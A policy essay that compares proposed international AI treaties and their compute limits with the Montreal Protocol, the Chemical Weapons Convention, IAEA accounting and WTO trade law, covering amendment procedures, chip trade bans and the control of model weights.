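Hydrofluorocarbons weren't on the list, so controlling them required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019. China and India accepted it in 2021, and the United States in 2022, six years after U.S. diplomats agreed to the text.

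A similar division would make sense for AI. Governments that had accepted a training limit might let a majority lower it from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, but they would want to ratify an extension to something new, such as controls on how people use finished models. The MIRI agreement separates the two less clearly, because the procedure for lowering the training limit can also move "the boundaries of restricted research". An official could therefore immediately make a new line of research illegal, at least temporarily.

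### From fifteen votes to two

The yearly conference in Miotti's draft treaty would review the 10^24 limit, which he expects to fall as algorithms improve. The draft's article on these reviews has no voting rule and leaves open whether a new limit would bind a state that disagreed. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a state that rejected a new limit could keep the old one for its own companies.

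Members of Miotti's draft treaty promise to negotiate an agency that would eventually set the limits. The agency could also lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. This would give a lot of power to an agency whose membership and voting rules have not yet been decided.

Article III of the 2025 draft treaty from the book *If Anyone Builds It* lets the Director-General, who heads the agency's technical staff, change three things immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. These are the training limits, the size at which a chip cluster is covered, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council has five permanent members and ten elected by the treaty's members for two-year terms. If it can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority of those voting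 decides.

The CWC and, in the copy on FAS's website, the 1996 nuclear test ban have the same 24-hour pause, but both then require a two-thirds vote. The book draft requires two-thirds for only a few decisions, such as appointing the Director-General or exempting particular kinds of training. Surely by mistake, it lets six votes raise the training limit for everyone when ten members, the quorum, are present, but requires ten votes to give a company an exemption for one medical model.

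The draft's rules for amending the main text are also confused. Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It* requires every member to accept an amendment, but also borrows the CWC's rule that a change counts as approved if the council recommends it and nobody objects within 90 days. The CWC uses that rule only for technical changes and puts disputed ones to a vote. Under the book's draft, a government that missed the deadline might be treated as having accepted a change to the treaty's purpose, while a single objection would block such a change.

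Scher and colleagues' MIRI agreement keeps the Director-General's emergency power and the thirty-day limit, but its council of the United States and China acts only by consensus. Changes are quick if the two governments agree. If they don't, either can block a change, whereas the fifteen-seat council could have outvoted one of them. Adding members would make the council more representative, but each new member would also have a veto.

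### How quickly does a compute limit go out of date?

If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a training run of 10^24 FLOP can do what used to take 10^24 × *g*^*t* FLOP. After three years, a limit fixed at 10^24 FLOP would permit the equivalent of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP if *g* is 3, and 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP if *g* is 6.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times their limit. Starting from the algorithms of that time, a developer could legally match the model after fifteen months if *g* is 3, or nine months if *g* is 6.

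Lowering the limit to compensate would soon bring it within reach of chips that the rules leave unmonitored. To hold ability constant for three years at the slower rate, the limit would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen unmonitored H100s could reach in 27 days. At the faster rate, it would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level at which monitoring now starts. The same chips could reach that in less than four days.

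Inspectors could restore the original two-year delay only by monitoring much smaller clusters. People would have to declare two RTX 4090 gaming cards at the slower rate, and even a single card at the faster rate. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

The older treaties' procedures look slow against these rates:

| Procedure | Time | Efficiency gain if *g* is 3 | Efficiency gain if *g* is 6 |
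|---|---|---|---|
| CWC technical change without objections, or Montreal adjustment | About a year | 3 times | 6 times |
| Novichok additions, from proposal to entry into force | 600 days | 6 times | 19 times |
| Kigali Amendment, from adoption to entry into force | 808 days | 11 times | 53 times |
| Interval between MIRI review conferences | 3 years | 27 times | 216 times |

Nobody knows the true rate. Scher and colleagues take their figure of three times a year from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, mostly at the research group Epoch AI. Ho's team estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. That range implies a gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year, which compounds to between 6 and 147 times over three years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about four times a year in January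 2025. A figure of six times a year is therefore pessimistic but not absurd.

An average rate may also be misleading for a treaty that keeps models small. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, reported in late 2025 that much of the gain between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help more as training gets larger, and that small models had improved far more slowly. If that pattern holds, a cap on training would go out of date more slowly than these calculations suggest. But developers can also improve a small model without inventing a new algorithm, by training it on the output of a larger one, and the MIRI agreement lets people keep using existing large models.

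The agreement restricts research on algorithms partly to slow this drift. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain to 20 percent, the limit would weaken as much in six years as it would in one year at the threefold rate. The restrictions would help less if someone still made a sudden breakthrough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

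### Fast changes and state consent

A new training limit would be out of date by the time it had gone through the CWC's procedure. The drafts' best answer to a sudden breakthrough is an official who can act immediately. But Article III of the MIRI agreement doesn't say that emergency changes may only tighten the limits. A Director-General could raise a limit on the grounds that a country outside the agreement was getting ahead, which is arguably a security risk too. Adding the words "more restrictive" would prevent this.

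A bigger weakness is that emergency limits lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve them. Large training runs often last for months, so a developer could wait for a limit to lapse and then start. It would be safer to keep a tighter limit in force until both governments voted to remove it.

Immediate changes are also hard on people who own chips. If the Director-General halved the limit for unmonitored clusters from sixteen H100-equivalents to eight, someone with twelve would immediately be breaking the rules, and might be within them again a month later. The CWC and the Montreal Protocol both normally allow six months before a change takes effect. An AI treaty could apply a lower limit to new training runs immediately but give chip owners time to declare their hardware.

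Governments outside the council would have to accept in advance whatever the United States and China later decided. Montreal's voting rule stops developed and developing countries from outvoting each other, and the MIRI agreement has no equivalent. Other states might still accept the arrangement if they feared superintelligence enough, but that is a lot to ask of countries such as India or France, which have their own AI industries.

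Delegation could cause legal problems in the United States as well. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. It held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members on these exemptions weren't enforceable as American law, because otherwise Congress might have unconstitutionally handed lawmaking power to an international body. In the Clean Air Act, however, Congress had already told the Environmental Protection Agency to follow the protocol if its members sped up a phase-out. An AI treaty would need a similar law, and Congress might be reluctant to pass one that let an international official change the rules overnight.

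Agreeing on a timetable in advance would avoid some of this. The Montreal Protocol's members accepted a series of dated cuts when they joined. An AI treaty could cut the training limit by two-thirds every year, from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^23 and then 1.1 × 10^23, unless members voted to stop. Governments would know what they were ratifying, and inaction would no longer weaken the treaty. However, if the research restrictions worked, the cuts would soon be stricter than necessary. A timetable also couldn't anticipate a breakthrough like the transformer.

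### Could expert panels supply the evidence?

Under Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, members must reassess their controls at least every four years with help from expert panels. One panel studies the ozone layer and another studies the effects of damage to it. A third, which includes many engineers from industry, looks at whether substitutes exist and what they cost. The panels only advise, and member governments decide on adjustments based on these assessments.

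The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. It has forty members and reports annually, but it doesn't cover military AI and its reports aren't supposed to prescribe policy. A treaty would need a panel with a narrower job. For example, it could choose a fixed set of tests and report how much computation the best known methods needed to pass them. It should report each year, because four years between reports would be far too long.

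An AI panel would have more trouble getting data. Ozone scientists can measure CFCs in the air whatever manufacturers report, but AI companies keep many of their training methods secret. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors would see the code for every declared training run above 10^22 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues expect this to keep the technical body "(somewhat) up to date" on algorithms. But declared runs may use only methods on the Whitelist, so inspectors would be unlikely to see a better method that someone had found in breach of the research ban.

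The panel's work would also overlap with the research the agreement restricts. To find out how little computation a given ability requires, experts have to look for more efficient methods, and publishing their results would help anyone who wanted to evade the limit. The technical body could let a small team do this work as "controlled" research and publish only the yearly rate of improvement. The United States and China could check the team's work, but other governments would have to accept the figure without checking it.

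## Can a ban on trade with outsiders push states to join?

Under the MIRI agreement, most governments would have to accept limits set by the United States and China, so they need a reason to join. One reason is that members can buy AI chips and outsiders generally can't. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in ozone-depleting gases with outsiders, and every country eventually joined.

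### The three steps in Montreal's Article 4

The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4* restricted trade with non-parties in three steps. The first covered the gases themselves. Parties had to stop importing them from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect, by January 1990. The export ban was weaker because it started in 1993 and bound only parties that were developing countries.

Richer members could keep selling to outsiders, but from 1993 those exports no longer reduced their official consumption, which the protocol calculates as production plus imports minus exports. If a country made 1,000 tonnes of CFCs and sold 200 to a non-party, its official consumption was 1,000 tonnes instead of 800, which left less room under its limit for its own industry. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that this encouraged exporters to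 persuade their customers to join. Amendments later extended the export ban to all members.

The second step covers products that contain the gases. Members drew up a list of refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and some ingredients for plastic foam. The list took effect on 27 May 1992, according to UNEP's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993). Members that hadn't objected to it then had a year to ban imports of the listed products from outsiders. Members never made lists for the gases they added later, partly because the main producers had joined by then.

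The third step would have covered products made with the gases but not containing them, such as frozen food and circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. Members had five years to decide whether a ban was feasible, and their technical panel advised against it. UNEP's *Report of the Ninth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1993) lists the panel's reasons. Many of these products kept no trace of the gas, and detecting it in the rest required laboratory tests that would be hard to organise. The phase-out might be over before the tests were ready, and almost every country with much to export had already joined.

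The panel called a ban "not practicable". The members met in Bangkok in November 1993 and, in UNEP's *Decision V/17*, found a ban "not feasible" at that stage. They asked the panel to review the question at regular intervals, and they have never introduced a ban.

The amended version of UNEP's *Article 4* is less strict about technology than about gases. Members only have to discourage exports of equipment for making the gases "to the fullest practicable extent" and refuse new subsidies, aid and credit for them.

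A state can also avoid the trade bans without joining if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the treaty's controls and has submitted data to prove it. The index beside UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* lists a decision on applying this exemption to Colombia, which still hadn't joined in 1993.

### Sales of chemicals to non-parties

The CWC restricts trade with non-members in stages that follow its three schedules of chemicals. Members may transfer Schedule 1 agents such as sarin only to other members, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. They could sell Schedule 2 chemicals such as thiodiglycol to non-members for the convention's first three years if the buyer's government certified the use, but they had to stop in April 2000.

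Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene to non-members still need only a certificate from the buyer's government. In it, the government must promise that the chemicals will serve permitted purposes and won't be re-exported, state the quantities, and name the final users. The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to consider stricter measures after five years, but they haven't agreed on a ban.

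The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions probably helped persuade the United States to join. American chemical companies warned they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention in April 1997, five days before it took effect. The restrictions haven't persuaded Egypt, Israel or North Korea, whose reasons for staying out are military. A government that thinks it may need chemical weapons, or wants its neighbours to be unsure whether it has them, won't join just to buy industrial chemicals.

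### Barrett's tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett has done the most to explain why the Montreal Protocol's trade bans might have worked. His *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) gives two reasons for putting trade restrictions in an environmental treaty. The restrictions can prevent leakage, in which production moves to non-member countries as members cut back, and they can make staying out so costly that countries join.

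Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) summarise a model that Barrett published in 2016. In the model, one of *N* identical countries decides whether to join a treaty that *z* others have already joined. Joining costs the country *Y*, and it gets back a fraction *b* of this as its share of the environmental benefit. Members and outsiders don't trade with each other, and trade with any one country is worth *g*.

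A country that joins keeps its trade with *z* members and loses its trade with the *N* − 1 − *z* countries still outside. If it stays out, the reverse happens. Joining therefore pays when:

*g* × *z* − *g* × (*N* − 1 − *z*) > (1 − *b*) × *Y*

Suppose there are 100 countries, members ban trade with outsiders, the net cost of joining is 20, and trade with each partner is worth 1. Once 60 countries have joined, the next country can trade with those 60 if it joins or with the other 39 if it stays out. Joining gains it 21 in trade, which exceeds the cost, so it joins. Each new member increases the gain from joining for the rest. If only 59 have joined, the gain is 19 and the country stays out. The treaty can therefore remain small even though every country would join if enough others did.

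Gorecki (2019), on a Columbia University blog, calls Montreal a coordination agreement because what each country wants to do depends on what it expects others to do. She contrasts it with the Paris Agreement on climate change, where each country has more excuse to do little when others do little. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point for Montreal, in which countries outside the treaty had fewer places to trade refrigerants as more countries joined.

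In the model, a trade ban won't work if the net cost of joining is above 99, or if a country is so nearly self-sufficient that trade with each partner is worth only 0.1. In either case, no number of members is enough to push others to join. A payment of 10 to each country that joins lowers the tipping point from 60 members to 55.

### South Korea, India and China

The OECD report treats South Korea, which joined in 1992, as perhaps the most important case. South Korea made 36 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to American and European markets.

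Most of those electronics were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, and members decided in 1993 that they couldn't ban such products. If fear of a ban led South Korea to join, the threat worked before anyone knew whether members could carry it out. An AI treaty probably couldn't repeat this, because governments can now read the panel's reasons.

The OECD lists other motives that South Korea shared with many countries, including public alarm about the ozone layer, a ten-year grace period for developing countries and access to new technology. Multinational companies had also made clear they were abandoning CFCs, so anyone who kept using them risked falling behind competitors. Chinese refrigerator exports fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, but the firms that switched to CFC-free designs increased theirs.

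Trade restrictions weren't enough to persuade India and China to join, because both had huge domestic markets and could make the gases themselves. Both said they would join only if they got adequate financial help. At the 1990 London meeting, members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra costs of complying. It started with $160 million for 1991–93 and a further $80 million to cover India and China. Few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before the meeting, and membership grew quickly afterwards.

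The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the trade bans from those of the fund. Its plausible account is that the fund brought in the two largest developing countries, and the trade bans then made it costly for most others to stay outside. By 1997 only 24 states had not joined. They had about 120 million people between them, and none was a significant producer.

Cheap substitutes may explain more than either. DuPont, the biggest American producer of CFCs, announced in October 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within about five years, given the right incentives. Some replacements saved money. Texas Instruments cut its cleaning bill by more than $300,000 a year by changing its production processes so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. In the model, cheap substitutes lower *Y*, which would have raised membership with or without a trade ban.

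*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* gives substitutes a similar role, and adds that most countries expected the benefits of acting to exceed the costs. Some influential countries even had reason to act alone. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* says some chemical companies had a commercial motive, because they were patenting the next generation of coolants and stood to gain if the treaty spread them worldwide.

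The Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons is a more recent but ambiguous test. By 2014 every country had ratified the Montreal Protocol's first four amendments, so the rules on outsiders mattered little for some years, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. Kigali made them relevant again, because a state that hasn't ratified it counts as a non-party for those gases. A 2024 opinion piece by Barrett and others, reposted as the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, credits the trade ban with making ratification worthwhile for every country. But that ban doesn't start until 2033, and the United States ratified in 2022 with the support of American manufacturers who already had the replacements.

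### Who may buy chips under Article VI

Article VI of the MIRI agreement sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between members, provided inspectors can track the chips, and a presumption of denial for sales to buyers in non-party states. Sales of chip-making equipment have no presumption of approval, even between members.

The 2025 draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies makes the same distinction between chips and the equipment for making them, and its notes explain why. Chips typically last only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for much longer. The drafters especially fear that a country might join, build its own chip industry with imported machines, and then withdraw. The Montreal Protocol is stricter on the gases than on the equipment for making them, but for chips it makes sense to be stricter on the equipment.

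These rules work partly like Montreal's Article 4, though Scher and colleagues don't cite Montreal as a precedent for them. Montreal restricts both what members buy from outsiders and what they sell to them, while the MIRI rules mainly restrict sales. South Korea feared losing customers under Montreal, but a country that exports electronics or cars wouldn't lose any under Article VI.

Under a presumption of denial, a term used in American export licensing, officials normally refuse a licence but may make exceptions. The Montreal Protocol sets out how a non-party can qualify for an exception, and Article VI would be better with a similar test. The test could allow sales to a non-party that kept to the training limits and let inspectors monitor its chips. This would also bring Article VI closer to the NPT, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards.

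Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would allow economic sanctions if those benefits weren't enough. The book draft's notes include a harsher incentive. Members may make and own chips "without a protective response from other states", which implies that outsiders might face one. The agreement allows attacks on AI facilities as a last resort, so a small country might join mainly out of fear, and its membership would then be weak evidence that the trade rules worked.

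### A narrow supply chain

AI chips suit a trade ban better than CFCs did in one respect, because they are harder for a country to make on its own. Belgian chemists first made CFCs in 1892, and by the 1980s several developing countries could produce them. AI chips depend on a handful of firms, and TSMC alone has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware.

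Barrett's model assumes identical countries, so its tipping point depends on how many countries join. For chips, it matters more which countries join. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all refused to sell to outsiders, an outsider would immediately lose nearly all its foreign supply, even if 150 other countries had not joined. The benefit of staying out would also shrink, because a country without chips can't train a large model.

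Taiwan is the awkward part of that list because China regards it as its own territory and keeps it out of most treaties. Taiwan couldn't join the Montreal Protocol but followed its controls, partly to avoid the trade bans. If an AI treaty treated Taiwan as a non-party, ASML would face a presumption of denial when selling machines to the company that makes most of the world's AI chips. Negotiators could follow the World Trade Organization, which avoided calling Taiwan a state by admitting it in 2002 as a "separate customs territory".

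The sales ban would also have to start sooner than Montreal's trade restrictions did, almost immediately and before most governments had decided whether to join. Montreal's restrictions came in stages that gave outsiders between one and five years to decide, and stockpiling gas in the meantime did limited harm because people eventually used it up. But a country that bought 1,000 H100s during a grace period could exceed the agreement's main training limit in twelve days and still have the chips.

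A threat to withhold exports also has to be credible. Barrett doubts that powerful trade restrictions always are, because they may hurt the countries that impose them. CFC makers were leaving the business anyway, so losing a few foreign customers cost them little. Chip companies would lose sales of their most profitable products and would lobby for exceptions. The United States has already loosened its controls on chip sales to China, although it considers China its main rival.

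### Renting instead of buying

A non-party that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them. If a health ministry outside the agreement wants a model to read X-rays, it can pay for computing time at a data centre in a member state and send its data over the internet. American export controls left a similar gap, which let Chinese companies legally rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy.

In their notes to the book draft, the drafters accept this because inspectors would monitor the chips and could make sure nobody used them for prohibited training. Monitoring deals with leakage, the first of Barrett's two problems, but accepting this arrangement makes the second worse, because a government that can get most of the benefits of AI from outside the treaty has less reason to join. The drafters suggest that a treaty could also ban outsiders from renting chips or using models through an API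 (a connection that lets other software send requests to a model).

Those bans would be much harder to enforce than a ban on shipping chips. Cloud companies can check where a customer is registered, but a firm in a member state could rent the chips and resell the computing time to outsiders. An AI company would have to find outsiders among millions of users, some of whom would disguise their location. Neither ban would affect a model whose weights people can already download, since outsiders could run it on whatever chips they had.

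Renting chips to non-parties has an advantage over selling them, though, because members can cut off a cloud customer in minutes but can't easily get back a chip they have sold. Members could let non-parties rent chips for approved uses and threaten to cut off any country that started building its own unmonitored data centres. This might bring in fewer members than a complete ban, but it would give the agreement some continuing influence over countries that stayed outside.

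### Products made with AI

A treaty could go further and ban imports of goods that outsiders made with prohibited AI, the equivalent of Montreal's third step. These goods might include software, chip designs, films or drugs, and most would carry no sign of how they were made.

The first two reasons that Montreal's panel gave would apply at least as strongly to products made with AI. A circuit board might retain a little solvent, but a drug molecule is the same whether a chemist or a model designed it. A developer who had broken a treaty would be unlikely to add the hidden watermarks that some companies put in AI-generated text and images. Even if customs officers could detect that AI had been used, they would also have to find out whether the model was legal.

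The panel's other two reasons depended on the ozone treaty's success. The panel expected the gases to disappear soon, and nearly all the exporters had joined. An AI agreement might have to last for decades, so there would be time to develop tests, if any were possible. But in its early years, goods from many more outsiders would need testing.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a way round this. An international organisation would certify countries instead of individual companies or products. Members could ban imports from uncertified countries of goods whose supply chains involve AI, and could stop exporting AI chips to those countries. The paper's summary lists the international bodies for aviation, shipping and combating money laundering as models. It doesn't mention the Montreal Protocol, although the import ban closely resembles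 the step that the protocol's members abandoned.

Certifying countries removes the need to test each shipment. Barrett makes a related point about carbon taxes at the border, which are hard to calculate because making two identical products in the same country can produce very different emissions. A restriction meant to force countries to join can be less precise than such a tax. But businesses increasingly use AI in almost everything, so a ban on goods involving AI could become a ban on most trade with the country. Members would find that expensive, and outsiders might doubt that members would impose it.

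### World trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally bars World Trade Organization members from banning exports or treating one member's trade worse than another's. A ban on chip exports to states outside an AI treaty would do both, so it would need to qualify for one of GATT's exceptions.

Article XX allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. The OECD thought several features of the Montreal Protocol would help defend its trade bans in a dispute. The ozone layer is an exhaustible resource, scientific panels had studied what was necessary to protect it, and countries broadly agreed on the need to act. Outsiders that complied with the protocol could also trade freely, so the bans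 did not depend on membership alone. No member had brought a case by 1997.

An AI agreement would have a weaker defence. It wouldn't protect a natural resource, and governments disagree about the danger to human life. Past World Trade Organization panels have found that a measure isn't necessary if a less restrictive one is reasonably available, and an excluded country could say it would accept monitored chips instead. In 1998 the organisation's appeal judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that didn't protect sea turtles, partly because the ban was too rigid about how those countries had to protect them. The judges accepted a more flexible version in 2001. Exempting outsiders that comply with its rules would therefore strengthen an AI agreement legally as well as diplomatically.

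The United States would more likely rely on Article XXI, which covers actions that a country "considers necessary" for its essential security. The article mentions nuclear materials and arms, which gives nuclear exporters a protection that chip exporters lack. It also covers goods for military use and actions taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a panel ruled that it could review whether such an emergency existed, and in 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of steel tariffs. Under the MIRI agreement, China would be defending the kind of restriction it challenged in its December 2022 complaint about American chip controls.

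A government that lost a dispute over the ban could avoid the result for now by appealing, because the World Trade Organization has had no working appeals body since 2019 and an appealed case stays undecided. Two other routes would give the ban a firmer legal basis. Article XXI also permits actions under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, so a binding Security Council resolution could cover the ban. Or WTO members could grant a waiver, as they did in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants trade rough diamonds only with each other. Restrictions on cloud rental would need separate treatment because they fall mainly under the agreement on services.

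### Would outsiders build their own chips?

Cutting countries off from chips may encourage them to make their own. South Korea was expanding its CFC production before it joined the Montreal Protocol, and some developing countries later added capacity to claim more compensation from the Multilateral Fund. American export controls have given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy chips from Huawei. A new supply chain outside the agreement would be worse than continued imports, because inspectors would know much less about it.

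The best reply is that the MIRI agreement would include China from the start. Export controls on China push it to build a complete chip industry, and it is probably the country best placed to do so. Under a joint ban, that task would fall to countries with much less to start from. Russia, for example, would have to replace Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory without Chinese help. It might manage to make older chips, and enough of these would still make a dangerous cluster, but the factories and their power supply would be hard to hide.

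This reply depends on both governments staying in the treaty. If China left after ten years, it would take its chip industry with it, and the remaining members could no longer threaten outsiders with isolation. The reply also gets weaker the longer governments wait, since Scher and colleagues expect the bottlenecks in chip supply to loosen over time.

Smuggling is a more immediate problem. Illegal trade in ozone-depleting substances reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the 1990s, but the ozone layer could still recover because the damage depends on the total amount released. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for several secret clusters, and Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence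 would endanger everyone.

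## Do "transfer", "possess" and "destroy" apply to model weights and algorithms?

The older treaties were written for things that are in only one place at a time and that an official can seize on finding them. Chips fit this description, even when smuggled. Article I of the CWC, as printed in the Irish Treaty Series (2000), forbids members to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain" chemical weapons or transfer them to anyone, and requires members to destroy any they have. AI treaty drafters have used some of the same verbs for model weights, which are files, and have tried to restrict algorithms, which are ideas.

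### How inspectors account for plutonium and nerve agent

The IAEA checks nuclear material much as an auditor checks cash. The operator of a plant measures its stock at the start and end of a period and records everything that arrives or leaves. Inspectors then calculate what the IAEA calls material unaccounted for:

unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. Its books show 530 kg. If it measures its stock and finds 521 kg, then 9 kg is unaccounted for. That is more than the "significant quantity" of 8 kg, the approximate amount from which the IAEA can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235.

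The method is imprecise because some plutonium sticks to the pipes and no instrument is exact. For plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, the agency expects a typical error of about 1 percent. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to extract about eight tonnes a year, so its annual error could be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals. The accounts are much more accurate when the material comes in whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. The unaccounted figure for these should be zero, and inspectors investigate if it isn't.

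The IAEA also estimates how long it would take to turn stolen material into bomb parts. Its estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel. These estimates help determine how quickly inspectors must detect a theft.

The rules for destroying chemical weapons, in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, also begin with a count. Members declare the total weight of each chemical, the coordinates of each store and the number of shells of each type. Inspectors check the quantities and attach seals. Members then have to convert the chemical "in an essentially irreversible way" into something unsuitable for weapons, and they can't bury it or dump it at sea.

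Members had ten years to destroy their chemical weapons, or fifteen with an extension, but the United States took 26. When it finished, OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed by all countries at 72,304.34 tonnes. That figure covers only declared stocks, and Syria apparently kept some back. Still, each tonne destroyed reduced the world's stock by a tonne.

### The three verbs applied to a file

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion weights at two bytes each, so the file is about 810 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send it in under two hours.

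When a plant ships plutonium, its stock falls and the buyer's rises by the same amount, and the IAEA matches the two records. Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who applied the IAEA's equation to a company's files would find nothing missing after a theft. The thief also wouldn't need weeks to convert the file into something useful, because it runs as it is on suitable chips.

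In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could do nothing about those that people had already saved.

Possession is just as hard to check, because copies have no serial numbers. A company can compute a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and search for exact matches, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Users often change weights by training the model further or by rounding the numbers to save memory. Rounding Llama's weights to four bits each shrinks the file to about 200 gigabytes, and the model still works nearly as well. Negotiators would have to decide whether the rounded version counts as the same model. If the owner encrypts the file, an inspector can't tell that it contains a model.

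Nuclear inspectors can sometimes use production records to estimate how much material a country should have. South Africa built six atomic bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. The IAEA then compared the records of the country's enrichment plant with the uranium South Africa still had, to estimate how much might be hidden. Inspectors could similarly use training records to find out which models a company had made, but they could not work out the maximum number of copies from those records.

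Destruction has the same weakness. A company could shred its drives in front of inspectors, and they still wouldn't know whether it had a backup in another country. CWC inspectors also worry about hidden stocks, but nerve agent takes up space, corrodes its containers and deteriorates with age. A government that hides a tenth of its sarin still gives up the rest, but a company needs only one hidden copy to keep the whole model.

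Because a government could update military software as soon as inspectors left, Scharre and Lamberth suggest controlling a physical feature that inspectors can see. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because missiles were easier to check than their payloads.

### Registers and destruction certificates for chips

Article V of the MIRI agreement requires each member's register of its larger clusters to list the location, type and quantity of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. A broken or surplus chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision or salvage parts without permission. Without these rules, an owner could report working chips as broken and sell them.

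The IAEA's equation works well for chips. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, receives 1,200 more and holds destruction certificates for 300. It should have 10,900. If inspectors count 10,880, twenty are missing, and measurement error can't explain the gap because chips are whole items. Twenty is more than the sixteen that anyone may keep without monitoring, so that limit works somewhat like a significant quantity.

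The IAEA warns that operators might borrow material from another site before an inspection or replace missing fuel with dummies, and both tricks would also work with chips. Inspectors could respond by visiting several sites on the same day and making each chip run a test calculation, but they have no similar test for a missing copy of a file.

### Llama 3.1 under Miotti's Article II

Article II of Miotti's draft requires members to prohibit the "transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is 38 times the limit. Miotti counts 32-bit operations and Meta used mostly 16-bit ones, but even half of Meta's total would be 19 times the limit.

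Other public models are harder to classify. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 operations, and DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic. If four 8-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation, the total could be as low as 0.75 × 10^24, just under Miotti's limit.

If a member had to apply the treaty to Llama, its government could order websites in its territory to remove the weights, which would stop most casual downloads. But the treaty can take effect with only two ratifications, so hosting the file might still be legal in many other countries.

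Universities, companies and hobbyists who already had copies would immediately be breaking the law and would have no set way to prove they had deleted the file. A ban on use would also be hard to enforce, because the full version of Llama fits in the memory of eleven H100s and the four-bit version fits in three. Neither setup is likely to count as one of the "large concentrations" of hardware that members have to report.

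Article IV of the draft requires emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, such as withdrawing API access. That works if the model has stayed on its developer's servers, but a developer such as Meta can't withdraw a file that people have downloaded.

The ban is easier to comply with than a duty to eliminate every copy, because members only undertake to "prohibit" possession. A government that passed a law and prosecuted the offenders it found could argue that it had kept its promise, even if thousands of copies survived. States already ban the possession of some files, notably images of child abuse. Those laws don't eliminate the images, but they are worthwhile because they let the police act and give large companies a reason to search for copies.

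A ban on Llama could similarly drive it out of ordinary business use. But it would do much less to stop someone from using the model to help make a biological weapon, because the people most likely to try this are the least likely to obey the ban.

### Accepting the released models

Scher and colleagues don't try to recall released models. They write that stopping people from using these models isn't feasible, but stopping large modifications is. Under the MIRI agreement, any training of a model created before the agreement took effect counts as "post-training", and a post-training run may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

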